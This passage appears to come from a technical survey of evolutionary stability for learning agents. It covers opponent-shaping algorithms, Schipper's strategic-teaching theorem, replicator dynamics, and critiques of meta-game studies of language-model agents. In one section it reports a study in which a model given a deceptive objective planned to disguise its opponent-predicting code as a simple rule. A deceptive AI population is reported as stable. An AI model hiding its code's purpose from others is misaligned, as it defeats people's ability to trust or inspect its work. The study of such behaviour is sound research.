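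Foerster and colleagues had tested LOLA against their own exploiter, second-order LOLA, which assumes that its opponent uses LOLA. It earned −1.17 against LOLA learners, less than the −1.04 that LOLA learners earned against each other. Foerster and colleagues suggested that LOLA might be stable among learning rules that follow gradients, and left open whether a global search could find an exploiter. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS both with a gradient method called PPO and with a genetic algorithm, a global search that tries many random variations and keeps the best. The genetic algorithm produced the strongest agents. Against LOLA, the PPO version earned only −1.03, and the genetic version earned −0.73.

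The matrix above combines the two versions, because Lu and colleagues reported the better result for each pairing. An ESS test should treat them as separate types:

- With PPO alone, M-FOS still invades LOLA, but it resists invasion by only 0.01. LOLA earns −1.02 against M-FOS learners, who earn −1.01 from each other. Ten runs are too few to rely on such a small difference without knowing how much payoffs vary between runs.
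- With the genetic algorithm alone, the payoff for M-FOS against itself is missing. It can't be below −2, since mutual defection is the worst outcome for a pair as a whole. LOLA earns −2.09 against this version and so can't invade. A naive learner earns −1.69, and could invade if the missing payoff were lower than that.

M-FOS also trained separately against each opponent before the measured matches. Its row is therefore a good test of how much an opponent trained against each type can exploit it. An agent that meets unfamiliar opponents would need a single strategy for all of them and might earn less.

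In the chicken game, a more dangerous version of hawk–dove, the result depends on whether M-FOS starts with a random strategy or chooses its first one. Two players who both drive straight lose 100 each, and LOLA learners tend to do this, earning −85.96 against each other. If M-FOS starts with a random strategy, LOLA earns 0.87 against it, while M-FOS learners earn −0.01 against each other. LOLA therefore invades, and the ESS is a mixture of about 99% M-FOS and 1% LOLA. If M-FOS chooses its first strategy, LOLA earns −1.5 against it and can't invade, provided that two such M-FOS learners earn more than −1.5 against each other.

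### Later shaping methods and language models

Several later algorithms correct faults in LOLA, such as its assumption that the opponent is naive even when the opponent is another LOLA learner. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that needs much less computation. It assumes that the opponent favours actions with higher estimated long-run payoffs, and tries to change those estimates.

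LOQA was tested in the Coin Game, in which two agents on a small grid earn a point for every coin they pick up, but an agent loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. The league included always-cooperate and always-defect as fixed opponents. LOQA agents earned about 0.3 from each other, close to the 0.35 of two full cooperators, and lost only 0.05 against always-defect. The small loss shows that LOQA protects itself well, but the ESS test depends on always-defect's score in that match, since always-defect can invade only if it earns more than 0.3 against LOQA. Training against earlier versions of itself made LOQA harder for always-defect to exploit.

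Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) found in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* that language models can shape one another too. Their experiments used copies of Gemma 2, a small model with two billion parameters. The naive learner updated its parameters after every 20-round episode, while the shaper updated only after five episodes and received a running count of past outcomes in its prompt.

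| Average payoff per round | Two naive learners | Shaper against naive | Naive against shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The shaper invades naive learners in all three games. Whether naive learners can invade a population of shapers depends on what shapers earn from each other, and the main results don't include that pairing. Naive learners can't invade in the prisoner's dilemma, because no pair can average less than the mutual-defection payoff of 1, and a rare naive learner earns only 0.10. In chicken, two shapers might both refuse to swerve, as LOLA learners do, and earn less than the 1.01 a naive learner earns against a shaper, in which case the two types could coexist. In the stag hunt, naive learners would spread if shapers earned less than 3.96 from each other.

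### Learners that infer what kind of partner they face

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, studied a learner that tries to work out its partner's type. Their Bayesian Reciprocator maximises

own payoff + B × partner's payoff,

where B is its current belief, between 0 and 1, that the partner is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. It starts with B = 0.5 and divides the remaining probability equally among the other types in the tournament. After each action it updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule, allowing for the possibility that the partner acted by mistake.

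In populations of ten that also included selfish and altruistic agents, the Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common type when partners met at least three times. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma without the Bayesian Reciprocator, always-defect prevailed in most conditions with frequent mistakes or small benefits from cooperation. Where cooperation succeeded, the leading strategy was win-stay, lose-shift if players moved simultaneously, and Forgiver if they took turns. When the Bayesian Reciprocator was added, it became the most common type in nearly all conditions, and cooperation spread to many conditions where always-defect had prevailed.

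The learner's list of possible partners matters as much as the analyst's list of types. In a donation game where the giver loses 1 and the partner gains 5, two Bayesian Reciprocators earn 4 each per round. Suppose the learner considers only three possibilities: Bayesian Reciprocator (50%), selfish (25%) and altruistic (25%). It then meets an alternator, which gives in odd-numbered rounds and keeps in even-numbered ones.

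A gift is strong evidence that the partner isn't selfish, and a refusal is equally strong evidence that it is, so B returns to 0.5 after one of each. The Bayesian Reciprocator gives whenever 5B is greater than 1, so it never stops giving to an alternator. The alternator receives 5 in every round and loses 1 in every other round, for an average of 4.5. This is more than 4, so alternators invade, at least while accidental actions are rare.

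If the learner's list also includes alternators, with the same initial probability as the selfish and altruistic types, the first refusal lowers B to about 4% and the giving stops. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues obtained similar results when they let all deterministic memory-one strategies, including the alternator, compete. But this is an easier test than meeting an unfamiliar type, because the learner's initial beliefs cover the types that take part. A learner of this kind also needs testing against newcomers missing from its list.

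### Schipper's theorem

An uncoupled learning rule cannot withstand every possible newcomer if it reaches a Nash equilibrium in every finite game that has an equilibrium without random choices. The economist Burkhard Schipper proves this theorem, mentioned earlier, in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*.

Some simple rules have both properties. In one of them, a player repeats its action if neither player changed actions between the last two rounds and its own action was a best reply. Otherwise it chooses at random. Two players following this rule eventually reach an equilibrium by chance and stay there.

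Schipper averages each rule's long-run payoff over all games and shows that each rule earns less against itself than some other rule earns against it.

The counterexample uses two firms that choose how much to produce. The first number in each cell is Firm A's payoff.

| | B: small output | B: medium output |
|---|---|---|
| **A: medium output** | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| **A: large output** | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

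Medium output is always better for A, and B's best reply to it is also medium output. So if both firms use the learning rule, they end at 13 each.

In a second game, large output earns A 17 and 14 instead of 15 and 9, while B's payoffs are the same. Large output is now always better for A, and B's best reply is small output. The learning rule has to reach this equilibrium in the second game. But B's rule ignores A's payoffs, so B can tell the two games apart only by what A does. If A plays the first game exactly as it would play the second, B learns to choose small output, and A earns 15 instead of 13. Slightly different payoffs would give A a similar gain, so the advantage remains when averaged over all games.

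Schipper calls this behaviour strategic teaching. In almost every two-player game where the learning rule would reach an equilibrium without random choices, a teacher can secure at least the payoff of a Stackelberg leader, the player who commits to an action first. It does so by acting as if its payoffs made the leader's action best in all circumstances. Averaged over these games, the teacher earns strictly more than the rule earns against itself.

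The teacher doesn't need to know the opponent's payoffs in advance. If the opponent's rule depends on a limited number of past rounds and doesn't change over time, the teacher can first observe the opponent's best replies and then start teaching. To do this, the teacher needs a longer memory than the opponent has.

People can also exploit an opponent's learning rule. Schipper describes an experiment in which students played a production game against a computer that always chose the best reply to their last move. One student found a cycle of four output levels that earned more on average than a Stackelberg leader would.

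The theorem still holds for games with two actions per player and for other classes in which learning usually works well. Schipper finds two classes where a rule can have both properties and be a best response to itself:

- **Games solved by removing dominated actions once.** Here each player can find its equilibrium action from its own payoffs alone. The prisoner's dilemma belongs to this class, and the rule's outcome there is permanent mutual defection.
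- **Common-interest games.** These have one pair of payoffs that is better for both players than any other. The stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 2 is an example. If both players already earn the highest possible payoff, a teacher has nothing to gain.

Neither class includes hawk–dove. Suppose a class must include every pairing of one player's possible payoffs with the other's. Then the result no longer holds if the first class grows by more than a negligible set of games, or if the second grows enough to meet this requirement.

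The theorem doesn't apply to LOLA, which, like FMTL, uses the opponent's payoffs. An uncoupled rule can still be an ESS of a particular matrix, because the matrix may not contain a suitable teacher and usually covers only one stage game. A natural newcomer to try against such a rule is an exploiter that imitates a player with different payoffs.

### Repeated games without an ESS

A learning rule is a strategy for a long repeated game, and if there is no limit on the available strategies, no strategy that avoids random choices can be an ESS in such a game. Two copies of such a strategy always follow the same course of play, so many situations never arise. A mutant that behaves differently only in one of those situations earns the same as the residents, both against them and against other mutants, so the residents' strategy fails the second ESS condition.

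In 1987, Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved the stronger result that no strategy without random choices can resist every combination of mutants in the repeated prisoner's dilemma if the game is likely enough to continue. As with tit for tat and always-cooperate, a harmless mutant can make a population vulnerable to a harmful one. García and van Veelen's result, described earlier, extends this conclusion to every equilibrium.

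One reply is that real players make mistakes. If every action has a small chance of going wrong, every situation arises sometimes, and the exact ties disappear. But this doesn't make tit for tat stable. In the game with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 and a 90% chance of another round, a tit-for-tat player whose partner defects by accident then earns 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, for an average total of 26.3 over the rest of the match. Always-cooperate restores cooperation immediately and earns an average of 30, so it invades.

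In 1989, Boyd showed that contrite tit for tat can be an ESS when players make mistakes. A contrite player accepts one round of punishment after defecting by accident, and otherwise retaliates only against unprovoked defections. The table gives the expected total payoff for the rest of the match against another contrite player, assuming no further mistakes.

| Situation | Following the strategy | Departing from it once |
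|---|---|---|
| Neither player has just defected | Cooperate: 30 | Defect: 29.3 |
| The partner defected by mistake | Defect: 32 | Cooperate: 30 |
| The player itself defected by mistake | Cooperate: 27 | Defect: 25.3 |

If both players defect by mistake in the same round, both cooperate in the next, and the totals are the same as in the first row. Departing from the strategy therefore lowers a player's total in every situation, and if mistakes are rare enough, no mutant can do as well as the residents.

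But these losses can be small. A mutant that never retaliates loses 2 points for each of its partner's mistakes. With a 1% error rate and ten rounds per match, it loses about 0.02 points per round. If average payoffs per round have a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs, detecting this difference takes at least 4,800 runs per cell. Contrite tit for tat also requires both players to agree on who defected first, so it can fail if they sometimes misperceive each other's actions.

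The other reply is to accept a weaker stability, such as the neutral stability of tit for tat without mistakes. For learning agents, the analyst should run the matches at the error rate expected in practice and report any remaining ties as neutral. Adding errors only to break ties would change the stage game, and which type is stable could then depend on an error rate the real agents don't have.

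## Checking two published analyses of language-model agents

An agent type can also be a language model, or a language model with a particular instruction. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave one model three different objectives. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared six models. Both studies built a meta-game from the payoffs and applied replicator dynamics to it.

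| Question | Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | Tewolde and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What is a type? | Kimi-K2 with one of three objectives | One of six models, all with the same objective |
| What adapts within a match? | The program that each agent submits, over ten revisions | The agent's choices, in response to the last three rounds |
| How many runs? | 10 per pairing | 3 per combination of models |
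| Which dynamics? | Replicator equation | Discrete exponential rule, 1,000 steps from equal shares |
| What is the main claim? | Cooperative and deceptive types are both stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma | Selection increases cooperation when the rules of the game support it |

### One model with three objectives

In an open-source game, each player submits a program that chooses its actions, and each program can read the other's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had the language model Kimi-K2 write the programs. All agents had to maximise their score. Payoff-maximising agents had no further goal, cooperative agents also had to avoid deceiving or harming their opponent, and deceptive agents could mislead their opponent when this helped.

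Each run had ten "meta-rounds". In each one, each agent wrote a program, and the two programs played a whole game, such as ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. Before writing its next program, each agent received its opponent's previous program and the record of earlier games. In the Coin Game, one deceptive agent planned to make a program that predicted its opponent's next move look like a simple rule for chasing coins.

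The agents did respond to each other. A second language model classified only 9.9% of the programs written after the first meta-round as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and moved towards variants of tit for tat. In the Coin Game, they grew more complex until shortly before the end, so ten meta-rounds may be too few to show the long-run outcome of learning.

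In the Coin Game, payoff-maximisers took over from every mixture of the three types. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable. The flow diagrams cover all possible mixtures, so these results don't depend on one choice of starting shares.

The stability results depend on the accuracy of the payoff matrix. If payoffs per round have a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs, then with ten runs per cell, the 95% interval for the difference between two cells is about ±0.44. This counts the ten meta-rounds of each run as one observation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner show average payoffs in a chart with error bars but don't print the matrix or resample it, so a reader can't tell how close either stable population is to being invaded. The appendix also lists 50 rounds for the prisoner's dilemma matches used to build the matrix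 and 10 for the pairings, so the chart may not show the entries used in the dynamics.

The number of rounds could decide whether the cooperative population is stable, because the agents know it in advance. Suppose the residents play tit for tat and earn 3 per round from each other. A newcomer that plays the same way but defects in the last round earns 3.2 per round over ten rounds and 3.04 over 50. It invades in both cases, unless the residents' programs detect the planned defection in the newcomer's code and retaliate. With the same standard deviation of 0.5, detecting the newcomer's advantage would take at least 48 runs per cell in the short game and 1,200 in the long one.

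The printed replicator equation is also missing a pair of brackets, which anyone reproducing the analysis should restore. Without them, the shares would not keep adding up to one. This is probably only a misprint, because the accompanying text describes the rule correctly.

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) tests stability more completely, using three personas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The researchers resampled the games within each pairing 2,000 times, looked for equilibria in every combination of personas, and classified the equilibria using eigenvalues. In their diagram, the colour of each arrow shows how many of the resampled matrices give the same direction to within 45 degrees. When the agents could communicate, the flow led towards the benevolent persona.

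Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe their results as approximate program equilibria. In a program equilibrium, neither player can gain by submitting a different program. Their replicator analysis tests only whether agents with one of the other two objectives would earn more. To support the stronger claim, they would need to search for programs that exploit the residents.

They acknowledge that they studied only two two-player games, assumed that agents can see each other's complete code, and used a model that may have learned well-known strategies from its training data. They suggest that cooperation did better in the prisoner's dilemma than in the Coin Game because tit for tat is easy to program, while the Coin Game requires reasoning about space and time.

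### Six models in four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Every model had the instruction to maximise its own points. The four stage games were:

- the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 5 and the one with the lower number gets a bonus at the other's expense
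- the trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns
- a public goods game for three players.

The models played each game once without any aid to cooperation, and then under several mechanisms. With repetition, the same players met for 15 rounds. With mediation, players could let a mediator act for them, and its action depended on which other players had done the same. With contracts, players could agree on payments that depended on their actions. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

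The researchers rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. They then started with equal shares of the six models and let the shares change for 1,000 steps. They interpret the changes in shares as users switching to models that perform better.

| Average payoff | Equal shares | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.072 | 0.021 |
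| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The rise under repetition is convincing because it occurs in all four games. The average rose from 0.77 to 0.98 in the prisoner's dilemma, from 0.33 to 0.99 in the public goods game, from 0.36 to 1.00 in the traveller's dilemma and from 0.89 to 1.00 in the trust game. The paper reports an error of ±0.141 for the combined figure of 0.587. This equals the standard error across the four game averages, so it measures how much the games differ and gives little information about noise between repetitions.

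Without a mechanism, the final population defected completely in three games. The remaining 0.021 comes from the trust game, apparently from just one of its three repetitions.

Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that three runs of a single combination may be too few for statistically significant results, so they base their conclusions on aggregates. If the standard deviation across runs were 0.5, the 95% interval for a difference between two combinations would be about ±0.8, which is wide for a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs from 0 to 3. Three runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation.

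Their example of a change in ranking shows how uncertain single combinations are. In one plotted run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B starts second-best and ends second-worst. But in the average over the three repetitions, it starts first, with 1.776 points, and ends third, with 1.472. Claude's starting average is 0.846, with an error of 0.624.

Such a fall is still plausible. Three players can earn at most 4.5 points in total, an average of 1.5 each, and contracts only move points between them. Qwen's score of 1.776 therefore depended partly on other models earning less, and Qwen can't keep scoring that high if those models become rare.

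### What a run from equal shares leaves out

A run that starts from equal shares reaches at most one stable state and gives no information about others. For example, suppose the only types in the repeated prisoner's dilemma from *CoopEval* are tit for tat and always-defect, and another round follows with probability 0.8, as in the experiment.

| Payoff to the row type | Tit for tat | Always defect |
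|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 2 | 0.8 |
| **Always defect** | 1.4 | 1 |

Both types are ESSs. Tit for tat takes over if it starts with more than 25% of the population, so a run from equal shares ends in full cooperation. A run that starts with 80% defectors would end in full defection. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under repetition, mediation and contracts, but also note that universal defection remains one. Testing whether cooperation resists invasion would require adding agents that always defect and starting some runs with a majority of them.

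The researchers also ran the stag hunt as a baseline. Without any mechanism, the average payoff rose from 3.67 to 5, the payoff when everyone hunts stags. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often failed to choose the stag, so a population made up mostly of these two models at the start might have ended differently.

The final state may not even be an equilibrium. Under the exponential rule with a step size of 0.1, a constant payoff difference d multiplies the ratio of two models' shares by e^(100d) over 1,000 steps. The ratio grows about 22,000-fold if d is 0.1, so the weaker model practically disappears, but only 2.7-fold if d is 0.01. Models with nearly equal payoffs can therefore both be common at the end, although one would eventually displace the other.

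Some models are tied because they behave identically. In the prisoner's dilemma without a mechanism, Claude, GPT-5.2 and the Gemini version without reasoning all earn exactly 1 against the final population. If they all defect, none of them is an ESS, but their mixtures may form an evolutionarily stable set. The appendix gives the payoffs for every match-up, so a reader could apply the column tests to the two-player games, but the public goods game requires the methods for larger groups.

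Tewolde and colleagues report only averages for reputation systems, in which partners change every round and can see one another's past behaviour. They say they cannot sensibly construct a meta-game in this case. No pairing has a fixed payoff, as is also true for learners that carry their strategies from one partner to the next.

### Adapting in context

The agents in both studies adapt in context, meaning they respond to a record of past play in their prompt while the model's parameters stay the same. Without the record, the adaptation is lost. In *CoopEval*, the record covers only three rounds, and contracts and mediation involve no repeated play. The matrices describe how fixed models respond to one another.

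Training on the payoffs would change a model's parameters, and could change how it responds to any prompt, including the instruction that defines its type. In experiments by Garcia Segura and colleagues, training did update the parameters of small Gemma 2 models, and pairs of naive learners ended up defecting against each other. The high cooperation among prompted models in *CoopEval* is therefore no evidence that models trained against each other would cooperate. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that future work use the payoffs from open-source games as a training signal, which would allow a direct comparison.

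### Results with other models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash with a method developed by Willis and colleagues. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An agent's type is one of these three attitudes, and the agent draws a new strategy of that type for every match. Four models and three prompt styles gave twelve combinations. For each combination, Zúñiga Bolívar ran 500 simulations of a population of 12 agents, each lasting until only one attitude remained.

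When the attitudes started with equal shares, the cooperative attitude won most often in ten of the twelve combinations, and the neutral attitude in the other two. The starting shares strongly affected the results. The payoffs for Gemini 2.5 Flash under a prompt that presented the game as a real-world situation help explain why.

| Payoff to the row type | Aggressive | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|
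| **Aggressive** | 1.290 | 1.796 |
| **Cooperative** | 0.985 | 2.574 |

A few agents of either type cannot invade a population of the other, and cooperators need to start with about 28% of a two-type population to take over. In the simulations, which also included neutral agents, aggressive agents won 24% of the runs when the types started with equal shares, but 65% when eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive. Aggression is not stable for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the standard prompt, because cooperative agents earn 1.890 against aggressive ones, while aggressive agents earn 1.000 against each other. Aggressive agents won only 12% of the runs in which they started with eight of the twelve agents.

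When each action had a 10% chance of being reversed by mistake, aggression won more often from equal starting shares in all twelve combinations. When the population also started with an aggressive majority, aggression's share of wins for Claude with the standard prompt rose from 12% to 60%.

The 500 simulations reduce the error from chance events in the population, but they all use the same sets of 75 strategies. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that the conclusions apply only to these sets, since the study didn't generate new ones for comparison. The results can change with the sets. In the paper's first version, two sets contained only 21 and 7 strategies instead of 75, and a correction that completed them changed the most frequent winner in one combination.

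A second study, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), applied the method to four Chinese models. In the first study, each company's models also translated their own strategies into code, so poor programming could have looked like a strategic difference. The second study used GPT-5.4 Mini to translate all the strategies. With the standard prompt and equal starting shares, the proportion of runs won by aggression ranged from 1% for Qwen3-Max to 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

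The cooperative attitude now won most often in six of the twelve combinations. When another model translated about a tenth of the strategies again, the most frequent winner changed in five combinations, and the cooperative attitude's total rose to nine. Every change was between cooperative and neutral, which earn nearly the same from each other, so small differences decide which of them wins more often. Aggression's share of wins moved by at most 4 percentage points. The finding that aggression rarely wins when the attitudes start with equal shares is therefore more reliable than any count of the combinations in which the cooperative attitude wins most often.

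One of the Chinese models, Kimi K2.5, is a later version of the model that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used. With the standard prompt, its cooperative strategies earn 1.879 against aggressive ones, more than the 1.073 that aggressive strategies earn against each other, so cooperation invades aggression. The earlier study instead found a stable population of deceptive agents. The two results don't contradict each other, because instructions to be aggressive differ from instructions to be deceptive, and the later strategies could not read the opponent's code or change between matches. They show that a stable uncooperative type in one set-up may have no counterpart in another.

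Other meta-games between language models also give mixed results. Zúñiga Bolívar cites tournaments by Payne and Alloui-Cros in which Google's models were aggressive and OpenAI's were cooperative, as in the first study above. Vallinder and Hughes tested older models in a game about giving to strangers and found that Claude cooperated most, followed by Gemini and then GPT. Willis and colleagues found that newer models made outcomes worse in populations of hundreds of agents.

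### Payoff scale and the meaning of an instruction

Multiplying every entry of a payoff matrix by the same positive number leaves its ESSs and the paths of the replicator equation unchanged. But if an analyst multiplies the payoffs in the stage game and reruns the matches, language models may behave differently, so the new matrix may not be a multiple of the old one.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, measured this effect in 10,000 games between copies of the same model. Each game was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, multiplied by one of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Cooperation varied with the factor in all five models, from 27% to 91% for Grok 4.20 and from 37% to 45% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

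The scale also changed the effect of instructions. A line in each agent's prompt described it as either cooperative or selfish. The table shows the cooperation rate of the "cooperative" agents minus that of the "selfish" ones, in percentage points.

| Model | No penalty above 1 | Larger penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
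| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |

When the penalties were small, all five models cooperated more under the "selfish" instruction. Qwen and Grok did so at larger scales too. Han and colleagues could not determine the cause, and their experiment doesn't separate the size of the numbers from the way they are written. The effect of scale also varied with the prompt's language, although the Arabic and Chinese versions worded the goal differently from the others.

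When instructions define the types, as in the study by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, an analyst should check how each type behaves before naming it after its instruction. The matches should also use the payoff numbers, wording and language that the agents will meet in practice. Rescaling payoffs after the matches, as Tewolde and colleagues did to combine their four games, is harmless because the models never see the rescaled numbers.

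## When learning inside an agent follows the replicator equation

So far, the replicator equation has described how agent types gain or lose shares of a population. It also describes how some learners change their own behaviour. In that case, the "population" is a single agent's set of action tendencies, and an action's share is the probability that the agent chooses it.

### From Cross's rule to the replicator equation

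The simplest learner of this kind follows a rule that the economist John Cross proposed in 1973. The agent chooses action j with probability x_j and receives a payoff r, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It then changes its probabilities:

- for the chosen action: x_j becomes x_j + αr(1 − x_j)
- for every other action i: x_i becomes x_i − αr x_i.

The step size α controls how far one payoff moves the probabilities. Since r is never negative, taking an action never makes it less likely, and higher payoffs raise its probability more.

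Let f_i be the expected payoff of action i. With probability x_i the agent chooses i, and x_i then rises by αf_i(1 − x_i) on average. With probability x_j it chooses another action j, and x_i falls by αf_j x_i. The expected change is therefore

x_i αf_i(1 − x_i) − Σ_{j≠i} x_j αf_j x_i = αx_i (f_i − Σ_j x_j f_j).

The sum on the right is the agent's average payoff, f̄. If one step counts as α units of time, the expected rate of change is x_i(f_i − f̄), which is the replicator equation. Here the factor x_i appears because the agent tries action i with probability x_i.

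Borgers and Sarin (1997) proved in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* that the learning process itself, not only its average, follows the replicator equation as α goes to zero. They describe the result as a "non-biological interpretation of evolutionary game theory".

The hawk–dove game with payoffs of 1, 0, 2 and −2 gives a numerical example. Adding 2 to each payoff and dividing by 4 brings them into the required range. Suppose the opponent always plays Hawk with probability 0.2, the learner currently plays Hawk with probability 0.5, and α is 0.1.

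| Learner, opponent | Probability | Scaled payoff | Learner's new probability of Hawk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk, Dove | 0.4 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Hawk, Hawk | 0.1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Dove, Dove | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.4625 |
| Dove, Hawk | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.475 |

The average new probability is 0.5025, a rise of 0.0025. The formula gives the same result. Hawk earns 0.8 on average and Dove 0.7, so the expected change is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.0025.

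With α = 0.1, a single step is mostly noise, since its standard deviation is 0.04, 16 times the average change. Smaller steps help because more of them are needed to cover the same distance, and their random parts largely cancel out. With α = 0.1, the probability of Hawk rises by 0.1 in about 40 steps, with a standard deviation of about 0.25. With α = 0.001, the same rise takes about 4,000 steps, and the standard deviation is 0.025.

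### Two learners, two equations

If the opponent also learns, its probabilities change too, and each agent has its own equation. For two Cross learners who play Hawk with probabilities x and y, the equations are, apart from a constant factor,

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 3y) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 3x).

These are the equations given earlier for separate populations of owners and intruders. The mixture with one third Hawks is unstable under them, so two learners that start near it move apart until one always plays Hawk and the other always plays Dove. With the scaled payoffs and α = 0.001, a small difference between them doubles about every 4,200 steps.

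The same happens to mixtures in other games. In terms of the log-odds u = ln(x/(1 − x)) and v = ln(y/(1 − y)), the equations become du/dt = 1 − 3y and dv/dt = 1 − 3x. Each learner's log-odds change at a rate that depends only on the other learner, so a cluster of nearby starting points can change shape but keeps the same area. If a mixture attracted all nearby points, that area would shrink to zero. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* (Sato and Crutchfield, 2002) derives this conservation property for any number of actions.

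In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen et al., 2015) shows that two Cross learners with very small steps circle around the equilibrium without approaching it. Larger steps can carry learners away from an equilibrium altogether. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) simulated rock–paper–scissors between two learners that use multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.1. After 2,000 steps, one learner's probability of playing Rock had drifted from 0.4 to 0.138, and both learners were much further from equal probabilities than at the start. Payoffs can look flat on a training chart throughout such a process, so a flat curve doesn't prove that learning has settled.

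The one-population equation applies to an agent that trains by playing against itself with a single set of probabilities. Then x always equals y, and in hawk–dove the agent learns to play Hawk a third of the time.

In a large population where learners change partners at random after every round, each learner k faces the population's average probability of Hawk, h, so its own probability x_k follows dx_k/dt = x_k(1 − x_k)(1 − 3h). All the learners stop changing once h reaches 1/3, whatever their individual probabilities are. For example, if half of them start at 10% and half at 70%, they end at about 7% and 60%, so the population as a whole plays the stable mixture although no individual does.

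### Learners that keep exploring

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q_i of what each action is worth. In the version considered here, the agent chooses among actions by the softmax rule, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q_i/τ). The temperature τ sets how much it explores, so 1/τ is its payoff sensitivity. Bloembergen and colleagues give the limit for small learning steps:

dx_i/dt = (α/τ) x_i (f_i − f̄) − αx_i (ln x_i − Σ_k x_k ln x_k).

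The first term is the replicator equation, and the second pushes the probabilities towards equality, much as mutation does in a population. The two-term equation is exact for frequency-adjusted Q-learning, which takes larger steps for actions it rarely chooses. It is an approximation for ordinary Q-learning, because the agent updates only the value of the action it has just taken.

With two actions, the probabilities stop changing when

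x = 1 / (1 + exp(−(f₁ − f₂)/τ)).

Game theorists call a state in which every player satisfies this condition a quantal response equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, two learners still cooperate 23% of the time when τ = 1, 10% when τ = 0.5 and less than 1% when τ = 0.2. An ESS of the stage game therefore predicts their behaviour well only if they explore little.

Exploration can also make a mixture stable. In hawk–dove with the original payoffs, two learners with a temperature of τ = 1 both end up playing Hawk 43% of the time, wherever they start, compared with one third at the ESS. With less exploration, at τ = 0.5, one learner plays Hawk 85% of the time and the other 4%. The change occurs at about τ = 0.73.

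Exploration doesn't guarantee that learning settles. Sato and Crutchfield studied rock–paper–scissors between learners whose memories slowly decay, which has the same mathematical effect as exploration. The learners' probabilities of choosing each move changed chaotically when a tie gave one learner a payoff of 0.5 and the other −0.365, but eventually followed a regular cycle when the second learner's payoff was 0.025.

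### Learners that follow a gradient

For the gradient learners described earlier, with two actions and a payoff difference d = f₁ − f₂, the probability x of the first action changes at a rate proportional to d, without the replicator equation's factor of x(1 − x). Many programs instead apply the gradient to the preferences from which a softmax calculates the probabilities, which adds further factors of x and 1 − x.

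| Learning rule | Rate of change | At x = 0.5, d = 1 | At x = 0.01, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient on probabilities | d | 1 | 1 |
| Cross's rule | x(1 − x)d | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| Gradient on softmax preferences | 2x²(1 − x)²d | 0.125 | 0.0002 |

All three rules favour the better action, but a rarely chosen action recovers about 100 times more slowly under Cross's rule than under the first, and about 5,000 times more slowly under the third.

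Such differences in speed can change which equilibrium two learners reach. Suppose that in a stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 2, one learner starts out hunting stags with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.3. Under the gradient rule on probabilities, the first learner gives up stag hunting faster than the second takes it up, and both end up hunting hares. Under Cross's rule, the first learner's probability changes slowly because it is close to 1, so the second has time to take up stag hunting, and both end up hunting stags. Over all pairs of starting probabilities, both learners end up hunting stags from 22% of pairs under the gradient rule and 26% under Cross's rule.

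A pure ESS is a safer prediction if it earns strictly more against itself than any alternative does, which makes it a strict equilibrium. In *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization*, Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2016) studied learners that maximise their accumulated payoffs minus a penalty. For every form of penalty they considered, strict equilibria attract learners who start close enough, and dominated actions disappear.

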